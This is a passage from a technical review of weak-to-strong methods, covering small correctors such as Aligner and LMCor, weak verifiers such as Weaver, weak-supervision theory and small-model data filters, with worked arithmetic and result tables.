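If the upstream model is right 50% of the time, and the judge keeps 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, accuracy among the kept answers is 73%, a gain of 23 points. Now suppose the upstream model's accuracy improves to 90% and its remaining mistakes are more convincing, so the judge keeps 85% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Filtering then raises accuracy only to 92.7%, a gain of less than 3 points. The gain shrinks mostly because there are fewer mistakes to remove. Even if the judge still kept 80% of correct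 answers and 30% of wrong ones, the gain would be only 6 points. But that judge would cut the error rate from 10% to 4%, while the judge that keeps more of the convincing mistakes cuts it only to 7.3%.

The formula gives the accuracy of the answers that the judge accepts, so it suits a developer who can leave the rejected questions unanswered. A developer who keeps sampling until the judge accepts an answer may gain less, because resampling only helps on questions that the upstream model sometimes gets right. Suppose the model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. After one answer per question, 73% of the accepted answers are right, as before. If the developer keeps sampling the rejected questions, the judge will eventually accept a wrong answer to every question in the second half, and overall accuracy will fall back to 50%.

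### Models that are capable but differently inclined

The arithmetic applies poorly to tone or excessive refusal. A model can know nearly everything a user might ask and still sound cold, so p has to refer to the quality that the corrector is meant to improve. Ji and colleagues report results consistent with this for Aligner-7B correcting GPT-4, with a net preference rate of 27.7% on the empathy prompts, 6.2% on dialogue summaries and −1.2% on TruthfulQA. GPT-4 had plenty of room to improve in empathy, as the judge understood it, but a 7B model could add little to its factual reliability.

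Refusals are a more extreme case, because a model that refuses a harmless question is unhelpful however much it knows. A wider capability gap therefore needn't make a corrector less useful. But the corrector has to supply the missing answer, so its own knowledge still matters. A small model can probably replace a refusal to discuss bleach with a sensible warning, though it may do badly on a question about a rare drug interaction. There is also less to correct as developers get better at training the large model itself on tone and when to refuse.

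### Aligner's bound

Ji and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for their training method. Let π be the upstream model and μ the corrector. Together they can reach a corrected answer y_c by way of any original answer y_k that the upstream model might write, so the probability of y_c is a sum over all of them:

π′(y_c|x) = Σ_k μ(y_c|y_k, x) π(y_k|x) ≥ μ(y_c|y_o, x) π(y_o|x)

The right-hand side keeps only the term for y_o, the original answer in the training set. Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the training set gives

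combined loss ≤ corrector's loss + upstream model's loss on the original answers

The corrector does not affect the last term. Training the corrector lowers the other term, which lowers an upper bound on the combined loss.

That limit is useful only if the upstream model is reasonably likely to write the original answers. Suppose the corrector gives y_c a probability of 0.5 after reading y_o. If the upstream model writes y_o with probability 0.1, the pair will produce y_c with probability at least 0.05. If a different upstream model writes y_o with probability one in a billion, the guaranteed minimum is only one in two billion.

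GPT-4 would almost never write the same text as Alpaca-7B or the other open models that produced the original answers in Aligner's training examples. Aligner did improve GPT-4's answers in the experiments, but this depended on how the corrector treated GPT-4's own answers, none of which were among those original answers. The theoretical guarantee is weak even for the models that produced the original answers, because any particular long answer is improbable.

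The bound also uses y_c as the target. If a stronger model's own answer is already better than y_c, lowering the loss moves the output toward a worse answer.

### The assumptions behind a small model's signal

Steering with the log-ratio signal requires a different justification, because a small model's log-ratio needn't rank answers as a well-aligned large model would. Ding and colleagues bridge this gap in W2S-AlignTree with two assumptions:

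π_small,tuned(y|x) ∝ [π_large,tuned(y|x)]^α

π_small,untuned(y|x) ∝ [π_large,untuned(y|x)]^α

Here π_large,tuned is the large model as it would be after ideal alignment, and α is a positive number that must be the same in both lines. Dividing the first line by the second and taking logarithms gives

small model's signal = α × large model's signal + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so both signals rank the answers identically. A search that maximizes the small model's signal therefore finds the answer with the highest true reward.

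Taken literally, the assumptions nearly rule out a capability gap. Raising probabilities to a positive power doesn't change their order, so the small tuned model and the ideal large model would have the same most probable answer to every question. A developer could get that answer from the small model alone.

Ding and colleagues add an error term, which can differ between answers, because real models will deviate from the assumptions. The ranking stays the same if the errors are small or roughly equal across answers. Suppose α is 0.5 and two answers have true rewards of 2 and 1. Their signals should be 1 and 0.5, but an error of 0.6 in favor of the second answer would reverse their order.

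The signal could be wrong if α differs between the two lines. If it is α₁ for the tuned models and α₂ for the untuned ones, the signal gains an extra term proportional to (α₁ − α₂) log π_large,untuned(y|x). This log-probability generally falls as an answer gets longer, so the signal could favor short or long answers regardless of quality.

Searching harder may also make errors worse, because the winner among many candidates is likely to be one that the small model's signal greatly overrates. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this signal may be systematically biased. Their search explores more candidates when the large model is uncertain, but it still uses the same signal to choose among them.

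The method can still work when both assumptions are false. If the tuned and untuned small models share a mistaken belief, it affects both models' probabilities and largely cancels in the ratio. This may be why Zhou and colleagues could improve a 70B model's answers with pairs of 7B models that gave much worse answers. Errors introduced by tuning don't cancel. For example, tuning may teach the small model to prefer confident answers on subjects it doesn't understand, and there should be more such subjects when the capability gap is wider.

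### Selecting data with a weak surrogate

*Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) provides the most relevant theory for filter models. In its setup, a developer has a large pool of unlabeled examples and a surrogate, a model that predicts their labels better than chance. The developer uses the surrogate's predictions to choose which examples to label, obtains their true labels, and trains a new model on them. Superfiltering selects from instruction data that already includes responses, so the analogy is loose, but in both cases a possibly weak model affects only which examples the final model learns from.

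For labels with two possible values, Kolossov and colleagues select each example with a probability proportional to

[q(1 − q)]^a

where q is the surrogate's predicted probability of one of the labels. The expression in brackets is largest when the surrogate is most uncertain. A positive a therefore favors hard examples, a negative a favors easy ones, and zero gives a random selection.

Hard examples are usually the better choice when data is plentiful relative to the number of parameters being trained. In simulations with only about two examples per parameter, easy ones were broadly better. Training on a selected subset can also beat training on everything. Kolossov and colleagues prove this is possible when the model being trained can't represent the true relationship exactly, and they observed it in an experiment on detecting whether driving photographs contained a car. Favoring hard photographs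 beat using all of them as long as the selection kept at least about 40%.

Below 30%, however, a mild preference for hard photographs (a = 0.5) did much better than a strong preference or taking only the hardest. This is a reason to be cautious about filters such as Superfiltering, which keep only the top 5% to 15% of examples by a difficulty score, although results from a simple image classifier may not carry over to language models.

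A more accurate surrogate doesn't always select better data, and overconfidence is one reason. Suppose the examples fall into two equally important groups, and the surrogate predicts that 1% of the first group and 30% of the second have a positive label. If θ is a group's true rate, the best number of examples to label from it is proportional to √(θ(1 − θ)), because groups with more mixed labels need more examples for an equally good estimate. Trusting the surrogate means labeling 4.6 times as many examples from the second group as from the first. But if the true rates could be up to 10 points higher, the safest plan is to use the worst case, 11% and 40%, which reduces the ratio to 1.6.

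In general, a developer should select training data as if the labels were less predictable than the surrogate's output suggests. A surrogate trained on little data may make less confident predictions, which would bring the selection closer to this rule without any deliberate adjustment.

Kolossov and colleagues tested surrogates of three strengths on the photographs, trained on 1,472, 7,360 or 14,720 images from outside the pool. With a pool of 34,345 images, the final model's error was about the same whichever surrogate made the selection. With a pool of 3,434, the weakest surrogate made better selections than the other two. Kolossov and colleagues connect this result with the worst-case argument, but they didn't test the connection or build a selection method from the argument. Another possible explanation is that favoring hard examples was the wrong policy for the smaller pool, which had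 fewer than two images per parameter. A surrogate that was worse at identifying hard examples would then have done less harm.

The weak models in this experiment were the same type as the strong ones but trained on less data, not smaller models. The strongest surrogate had also learned from four times as many labeled images as the small pool contained, and a developer who had those labels would train on them directly. So the theory gives a reason why a better filter might not choose better data, but it doesn't imply that a filter's size is irrelevant. In the Superfiltering experiments, the data Llama2-7B selected for its own training was much better than the data GPT-2 selected for it.

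### Training on a weak model's labels

For weak-to-strong generalization, where a large student trains on a small supervisor's labels, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

where all three terms are mean squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

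The result requires that the student's possible functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in it. The set must include the true function, and training must find the member closest to the supervisor's labels. Under these conditions, the lines from the trained student to the supervisor and to the true function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the true function is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

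*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy loss. Real neural networks don't form convex sets, so the paper also considers weighted combinations of k strong models, for which a similar result holds with an error term that vanishes as k grows.

The student's disagreement with its supervisor helps here because the student has tried to fit the labels and can't reproduce some of the mistakes. Disagreement from random guessing wouldn't help. A wider capability gap makes the student more likely to be able to represent the truth, but if the student is also flexible enough to fit every mistake, the disagreement goes to zero and the guaranteed gain disappears.

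In *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming convexity. They show that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most an amount on the order of the square root of the disagreement between student and supervisor. A student that fits the weak labels perfectly, with unlimited data, is therefore no better than its supervisor.

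*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a strong model can learn something its weak supervisor doesn't know. It uses artificial data with easy and hard clues. The weak model can't learn the hard clues, so it does no better than chance on examples that have nothing else. But many examples contain both kinds, as a picture of a dog might show both a face and a tail. The weak model labels these correctly from the easy clue, and the strong model can then learn the hard clue from the same examples. If this carries over to language models, a wide capability gap is most harmful when few examples combine clues the weak model understands with clues only the strong model can learn.

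Oh and colleagues also found that when data was abundant, the student corrected many wrong labels early in training, but its error rose back close to the supervisor's when it was trained until it fitted every label.

More labels can also hurt a student, even one trained fully from the start. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) first studies a teacher and student of equal capacity, both fitted by linear regression. With fewer teacher-labeled examples than input dimensions, the student can reproduce only part of the teacher's solution. If that part has more signal than noise, the student beats the teacher. Once the student has at least as many examples as dimensions, it copies the teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

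They then gave the student more features than the teacher, which made it the stronger model. In one of their settings, inputs have 400 dimensions, 20 of which carry the signal, and the teacher has 16 features and the student 320. Their formulas imply that the student beats the teacher with about 45 to 143 labeled examples, does worse with 143 to 649, and beats it again with more than 649. In the first range, the student has too few labels to copy all of the teacher's errors. Above 649, it still can't copy them all because it has too few features, and more labels only reduce random error. A student with more than 400 features wouldn't have this limit, and more than 400 labels would make it an exact copy of the teacher.

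These are linear models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which too many teacher-labeled examples removed the student's advantage even when the capability gap was large. Weak-to-strong preference optimization may carry a similar risk, because a large model that perfectly matches the log-ratio of a pair of small models also matches their mistakes.

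## Tests of correction and selection as the larger model improves

The arithmetic predicts that corrections from an unchanged small model will help less as the larger model improves and will eventually do harm, at least on questions with right and wrong answers. Few experiments test this directly. The results of the clearest one, from 2023, roughly fit the prediction.

### A corrector that merges several candidates

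*Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) introduced LMCor, a corrector with 250 million parameters. Unlike Aligner, each LMCor model learns a single task and reads several answers at once. The larger model, usually Google's PaLM, receives a few worked examples in its prompt and writes five candidate answers, four by random sampling and one by choosing the most likely token at each step. LMCor then reads the original input with all five candidates and writes the final output. It can copy a candidate, combine parts of several, or make new edits.

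To train LMCor, Vernikos and colleagues collected a large model's candidate answers for the examples in a task's training set and fine-tuned a small T5 model to produce the reference answer from them. They reasoned that the candidates often have different strengths, so combining them could give a better answer than any one of them. In the paper's illustration, LMCor rewrites the first candidate, taking "American" from the second and "the Nobel" from the third.

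For grammar correction, LMCor was trained once on candidates from PaLM-62B and then attached to a smaller and a larger PaLM without retraining. The scores are F0.5, which weights precision above recall, so a wrong edit lowers the score more than a missed error does.

| System | PaLM-8B | PaLM-62B | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM alone | 48.6 | 59.9 | 65.4 |
| PaLM and LMCor, one candidate | 61.4 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
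| PaLM and LMCor, five candidates | 61.9 | 62.5 | 65.2 |

With five candidates, the gain fell from 13.3 points to 2.5 and then became a loss of 0.2. With one candidate, LMCor made the largest model 1.8 points worse. The extra candidates evidently helped LMCor preserve PaLM-540B's good answers. Vernikos and colleagues suggest that varied candidates keep LMCor from overfitting to one model's outputs. Agreement among the candidates may also have indicated what LMCor should leave unchanged.

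A developer could get 10.8 points of PaLM-8B's 13.3-point gain by using the small T5 model alone. That model scored 59.4 when Vernikos and colleagues fine-tuned it to correct grammar without any candidates.

The same issue arises in the other three tasks. The next table compares the large model alone, the fine-tuned small model alone, and the two together. The large model is PaLM-62B except in translation, where it is the 2.9-billion-parameter XGLM. ROUGE-2 and BLEU measure overlap with reference texts.

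| Task | Large model alone | Small model alone | Large model with LMCor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction (F0.5) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Restaurant descriptions from data (ROUGE-2) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| One-sentence news summaries (ROUGE-2) | 10.5 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| English-German translation (BLEU) | 17.3 | 23.3 | 25.2 |

The large model's candidates barely improved the small model's restaurant descriptions and made its summaries slightly worse. Vernikos and colleagues chose tasks on which large models given a few examples do worse than specialized models, so the small model started with an advantage. PaLM also did much better on summaries when trained directly, with the fine-tuned 540B model scoring 21.2, well above LMCor.

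LMCor's advantage on grammar correction shrank as the corrector grew. Its lead over a T5 of the same size fine-tuned without candidates fell from 3 points at 250 million parameters to 0.5 at 11 billion. At the larger size, the fine-tuned T5 was better at the task than PaLM-62B, so PaLM's candidates had little to add. Merging thus seems to work best when the two models are about equally good at the task but have different strengths. The small model should do the task itself if the upstream model is much worse, and has little left to correct if the upstream model is much better.

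Correcting a strong specialized model gave a similar result. Vernikos and colleagues trained a corrector for Pegasus, a leading summarization model at the time, and the ROUGE-2 score of Pegasus's summaries went from 23.9 to 23.8 after correction.

PaLM-540B dates from 2022. Neither LMCor's experiments nor the newer studies of verification and weak supervision discussed below test a small corrector on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026.

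### Detecting a stronger model's mistakes

Verification only requires deciding whether an answer is correct, so researchers can easily test it on many models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 models check answers from all 15, including its own. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, all with known answers. Each verifier received a problem and one proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

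Verifiers accepted most correct answers whichever model had written them, but they caught a much smaller share of mistakes as the models they checked improved. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, so parameter count was a poor guide to which model was stronger.

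Suppose both upstream models were right 80% of the time and the verifier accepted every correct answer. Rejecting 68% of the wrong answers would raise the accuracy of the answers it accepted to 92.6%, while rejecting 17% would raise it only to 82.8%.

This drop in rejection rates occurred because stronger models' mistakes were more convincing. Strong models fail only on hard problems, where mistakes are harder to spot, but Zhou and colleagues controlled for difficulty by measuring the rates on problems that every model got wrong at least once. A separate language model checked the wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers, and found fewer of these in stronger models' work. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, leaving no obvious flaw.

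Problem difficulty mattered more for recognizing correct answers. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they sometimes rejected a correct answer because their own was wrong. On hard problems, 39% of false rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A larger verifier doesn't necessarily fix this. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy leveled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

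These patterns affect how much a developer gains by discarding answers the verifier rejects. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the verifier, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and 2.5 points after. Filtering most helped weak and medium models, whose mistakes GPT-4o could still detect.

For the strongest upstream models, it made little difference whether GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B did the checking, and neither helped much. Gains in mathematics were at most about 10 points, including on very easy and very hard problems. In these cases, a weak verifier is a reasonable substitute for a strong one mainly because the strong one helps too little to justify its cost.

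### Combining many verifiers

Several weak verifiers may catch mistakes that one would miss. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 verifiers (reward models and language-model judges with up to 72 billion parameters) scored every answer. Weaver then picked the answer most likely to be correct.

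Simply averaging the scores works badly because some verifiers are much better than others. Weaver first turns each score into a yes-or-no vote and drops the least reliable verifiers. It then estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. If Y is whether an answer is correct and S_i and S_j are two verifiers' votes, it assumes

P(S_i, S_j) = Σ_Y P(S_i | Y) P(S_j | Y) P(Y)

The assumption is that two verifiers' votes are independent once we know whether the answer is correct. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Two verifiers that are each right 80% of the time should then agree on 68% of answers, while two that are each right 60% of the time should agree on only 52%. High agreement therefore suggests high accuracy. But verifiers that share a bias also agree often, so the method can overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding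 verifiers, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard examples.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Most common answer of 100 | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
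| Highest-ranked single reward model | 78.2 | 49.7 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 72.7 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Perfect selection from 100 | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver's average was slightly above the 86.7% that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored with one answer per question. These large gains are compatible with the disappointing results for single verifiers, since the highest-ranked reward model barely beat choosing the most common answer. Weaver also picks the best-scoring of 100 answers, while Zhou and colleagues averaged over every answer the verifier accepted.

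Weaver, which uses weak verifiers to select among a model's answers, beat choosing the most common answer by 12.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.0 points for the 70B model. But the larger model also had larger verifiers, with up to 72 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, so the experiment doesn't show that weak verifiers would stay effective when the model generating the answers improves. A fixed set of 8B verifiers might have helped the larger model less. Weaver also performed poorly on AIMO 2024, a very hard mathematics set, because so few of the 100 candidate answers were correct.

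Weaver also needs correct answers for about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten, to estimate how often the upstream model is right. Training the weights directly on so few labels gave results about 20 points lower than using labels for every question. The paper also explores grouping questions by the upstream model's success rate, which seems to require many more labels.

The verifier used in deployment can be small. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model, less than a hundredth the size of the model it was checking, to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. On held-out data from GPQA Diamond, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance. As with Aligner, though, much of what the small model learned came from larger models, and it learned to judge this particular benchmark.

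### Training on a small model's preferences

On tone or general helpfulness, a small model may still have something to teach a larger one. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) proposes a method called ConG for passing this on by training. It starts with an untuned and a tuned version of a small model. At each step, every plausible next token gets the score

(1 − α) log(π_tuned / π_untuned) + α log π_tuned

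The first term is the log-ratio signal, so a low α exaggerates whatever tuning changed, and α = 1 gives the tuned model's ordinary output. The method excludes tokens to which the tuned model assigns very low probability, because a large ratio between two tiny probabilities means little. The large model first learns to imitate the resulting answers, then undergoes direct preference optimization with those answers as preferred and its own as rejected.

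The paper used 3-billion-parameter models to train models of 7 and 8 billion. The table averages four win rates from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Model in training | Before | Imitating the tuned small model | Weak-to-strong preference optimization | ConG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.2 | 35.9 | 25.6 | 52.7 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 26.5 | 27.2 | 18.1 | 41.6 |

The third column shows a re-test of the method that Zhu and colleagues had found better than direct preference training. In this test, the method made both models worse. Its results may depend heavily on the settings, and developers of a competing method ran the re-test, so this one failure doesn't refute the original result.

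The averages probably overstate ConG's gains. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen's raw win rate rose by 21.7 points, but its length-controlled rate rose by only 10.7, so longer answers may account for much of the raw gain. ConG changed how the model answers without adding much to what it can do. Scores on tests with right answers hardly changed. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen went from 80.4% to 80.2%.

The supervisors also weren't really weaker on these benchmarks. A 3B Llama model tuned, like the supervisor, with direct preference optimization beat the 8B model on all four measures before ConG was applied. The corresponding 3B Qwen model beat the 7B model on three of the four.

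### Why the gap can both help and hurt

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports two findings about model size that seem to conflict. Students gained more from supervisors closer to their own size. A 7B student, for instance, improved more under a 7B supervisor than under a 1.5B one. But larger students also gained more, and a 7B student under a 3B supervisor improved more than a 3B student under a 1.5B supervisor.

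The first comparison keeps the student the same and improves the supervisor, which should produce better training examples. The second enlarges both models and keeps their size ratio roughly the same. A larger student may learn more from the same examples, but this one also had a better supervisor, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A fairer test would use the same 1.5B model to supervise both a 3B and a 7B student.

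Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, though on classification. They kept Qwen2.5-0.5B as the supervisor and trained students of different sizes on its labels. The supervisor had learned from different data from the data it labeled, such as reviews by other people or medical questions from another country's exams. The ceiling is the performance of the same student when trained on correct labels.

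| Task and student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30% |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen2.5-14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 50% |
| Medical exam, Meditron-7B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 18% |
| Medical exam, Meditron-70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% | 18% |

In both cases, the larger student gained more from the same supervisor. A wider capability gap can therefore help if the student is better, but hurt if the supervisor is worse. In the medical tests, weak supervision still left Meditron-70B 8.8 points below its ceiling, with accuracy little better than guessing among four options.

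This doesn't carry over directly to correction, because a better upstream model can't overrule LMCor.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

A weak supervisor becomes less reliable when it labels data unlike its training data. Jeon and colleagues trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label versions with blur, noise and other corruptions. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the stronger model did worse than the small classifier.

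The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. It first trains the student on examples where all the supervisors agree, then adjusts the weights and the student together. In most cases, the most accurate supervisor received the most weight, even though the method was never given the correct labels. On Amazon reviews, RAVEN raised the 7B student's recovery from 30% to 86%, but the 14B student's only from 50% to 54%.

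Another experiment tested whether supervision about helpfulness could carry over to harmlessness. Small reward models trained on human judgments of helpfulness labeled pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and these labels were used to train a 7B student model. Judged by GPT-4o, the student recovered 22% of the gap with one supervisor and 59% with RAVEN. Supervisors trained on harmlessness gave similar results, 23% and 53%, but the helpfulness experiment used three times as much data to train the student.

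A student model's gain over its teacher on one dataset can also be a poor guide to its gain on others about the same quality. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained on one helpfulness or harmlessness dataset and tested on others about the same quality. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback beat its teacher by 1.7 points on that dataset, 5.8 on HelpSteer3 and only 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

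On unfamiliar datasets, students with ordinary weak supervision fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.2 of those points to the teachers' weak labels. The other 5.2 would have been lost even if the students had been trained on human labels from the original dataset.

ANCHOR penalizes the student when its internal representations of an answer move too far from those of the original pretrained model. The penalty reduced the loss from weak labels to about 0.2 points, but it didn't always work. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was still 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

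The same experiments help explain why results for harmlessness and style differ from those for mathematics. Judging by the published scores, an 8B model trained on human labels beat its much smaller teacher by only 0.1 to 3.4 points on the harmlessness datasets, and by 0.3 to 5.3 points for helpfulness. A small model trained on good human labels can predict which answer people prefer almost as well as a larger one. This may be why Aligner made GPT-4's answers more harmless but no more reliable on factual questions.

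But choosing between two answers in an existing dataset is easier than spotting subtle harm in a very capable model's answer. If stronger models' harmful answers become more convincing, as their mathematical mistakes do, small judges could start to miss them too, but none of these experiments measured this.

### Choosing a supervisor

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the most accurate of several small models can be the wrong choice of supervisor, because a student inherits some kinds of mistakes more than others.

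Suppose the correct answers lie on a straight line and the student can only learn straight lines. One supervisor's predictions wobble around a slightly wrong line. Its mean squared error is 10, of which 9 comes from the wobbles and 1 from the wrong line. Another supervisor's predictions form a straight line in the wrong place, with an error of 4. The student can't reproduce the wobbles, so with enough data its error is 1 if it learns from the first supervisor and 4 if it learns from the second, even though the first supervisor is less accurate.

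In Li and Cai's synthetic experiments, supervisors' accuracy predicted their value to the student moderately well when their errors had no particular structure, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The correlation fell to 0.34 when the errors were structured. Li and Cai leave open how often this happens with real models.

Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors make exactly the same predictions but the correct answers differ. The student does worse than its supervisor in one situation and better in the other. Without correct labels, a developer can't tell which situation applies, even with more unlabeled data.

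A developer may need only a limited number of correct labels, though, because combining m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. With n correctly labeled examples, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n. The proof assumes that the student's predictions are a linear function of its training labels and that error is measured as squared error, so it applies only loosely to fine-tuning a language model.

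RAVEN's success without correct labels is consistent with this result. Its supervisors mostly differed only in their random starting points, so they may have made similar kinds of errors, and accuracy would then be a good guide to student quality. Jeon and colleagues found that more accurate supervisors produced better students. When supervisors differ more, a developer would be safer testing the resulting students on a small labeled sample of the data those students will face.

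## Re-tests of small-model data filters on larger and newer models

A developer who filters training data also has to test the target model after training, because neither the filter model's size nor how closely its ranking of the data matches the target's shows how good the result will be. The Superfiltering experiments used target models with at most 13 billion parameters. Later experiments include targets of about 70 billion parameters and filters newer than GPT-2. They also compare the filters with much simpler rules, which are hard to outperform.

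### Random selection and long responses

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested published selection methods on large, varied instruction datasets. It selected 10,000 examples with each method and compared the results with five random selections. No method consistently beat the average random score by more than 1%, and none was significantly better (all p-values were above 0.05). Five random runs may be too few to detect a small advantage, but a small advantage might not justify the compute needed to score every example.

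*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) similarly found that random selection beat all but two of the methods it tested. The best method, RDS+, beat random selection at every selection size tested. Training on 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+, about 6% of the pool, scored almost the same as training on the whole pool (50.8 against 50.9), and training on more than a million scored higher. RDS+ represents each example by a weighted average of a model's internal activations and picks the examples most similar to samples of the tasks the developer cares about. IFD scores don't use such samples, which may explain much of the difference.

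Another simple rule is to take the longest responses. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) applied it to OpenHermes, a dataset of about a million examples. Mistral-7B scored 6.97 on MT-Bench after tuning on 1,000 long responses, compared with 7.22 after tuning on the full million. The comparison doesn't include a model tuned on 1,000 random examples, so it's unclear how much choosing long responses helped. In another test, three models wrote a pirate captain's speech. The paper described the speech from the model tuned on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses as detailed and vivid, and those from models tuned on an AlpaGasus selection and on all of Alpaca as less detailed.

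IFD has done no better than random selection on tests that mostly have right answers. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, selected 10% of a mixed dataset of math, code and general instructions and averaged the results over eight benchmarks. IFD scored 55.4 with Qwen2-7B and 30.0 with Llama2-7B, while random selection scored 55.5 and 30.1. The target model computed these IFD scores, so a weak filter model can't explain the result. The target's own IFD scores had worked best in the Superfiltering experiments, but the judges there compared open-ended answers. This difference is consistent with IFD mostly selecting long, detailed answers, which such judges may favor. To show that IFD adds anything more, a developer would need to compare it with both random selection and the longest responses from the same pool.

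### How gradient-based selection works

Many newer filters estimate whether training on an example would help with a particular task. Suppose a model takes one small training step on a candidate example z. The loss on another example z′ then falls by approximately

η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

where η is the learning rate (the size of the step) and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, and a question from the target task has the gradient (2, 1). A candidate with the gradient (1, 1) gets a product of 3, so training on it should help with the question. A candidate with (1, −2) gets 0 and should make no difference, while one with (−1, 0) gets −2 and should do harm.

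TracIn, an early method of this kind, adds up these products over several checkpoints saved during training. LESS adapts the idea to language models. It briefly trains adapters on a random sample of the data, compresses each example's gradient to a few thousand numbers, and compares the gradients' directions, not their lengths. Computing a gradient for every candidate is even slower than computing a perplexity, so there is a strong incentive to use a smaller model.

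### Small filters for 70-billion-parameter targets

SPICE uses gradients to find a varied set of examples, without needing samples of a target task. An example adds the most information if its gradient points in a direction that the examples already chosen don't cover. But Chang and colleagues found that choosing by information alone often selects examples that pull the weights in opposing directions, which makes each further example less useful. They therefore subtract a penalty:

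score = information gain − λ × max(0, −cos(g, ḡ))

Here g is the candidate's gradient, ḡ is the average gradient of the examples chosen so far, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. With the default λ of 0.1, a candidate loses 0.1 if its gradient points in exactly the opposite direction to ḡ, and nothing if the angle is 90 degrees or less.

With 10% of the data, SPICE raised Qwen2-7B's average to 58.0, compared with 56.4 for the full dataset. Nearly 40% of that gain came from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count. For Llama2-7B, the gain was only 0.3 points.

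Chang and colleagues then varied the filter and the target. The scores below are averages over tests of knowledge, math and code. The last three columns give the scores of targets tuned on the 10% of the data that each filter chose.

| Target | Untuned | All data | Llama2-7B filter | Qwen2-7B filter | Qwen2-0.5B filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 29.8 | 30.5 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 62.0 | 65.2 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
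| Qwen2-72B | 77.2 | 77.5 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Llama2-7B | 22.2 | 23.6 | 24.1 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| Llama2-70B | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 51.4 |

Filter size made almost no difference within the Qwen2 family. The 0.5B filter came within 0.2 points of the 7B filter for both larger targets, and did slightly better when the target was the 0.5B model.

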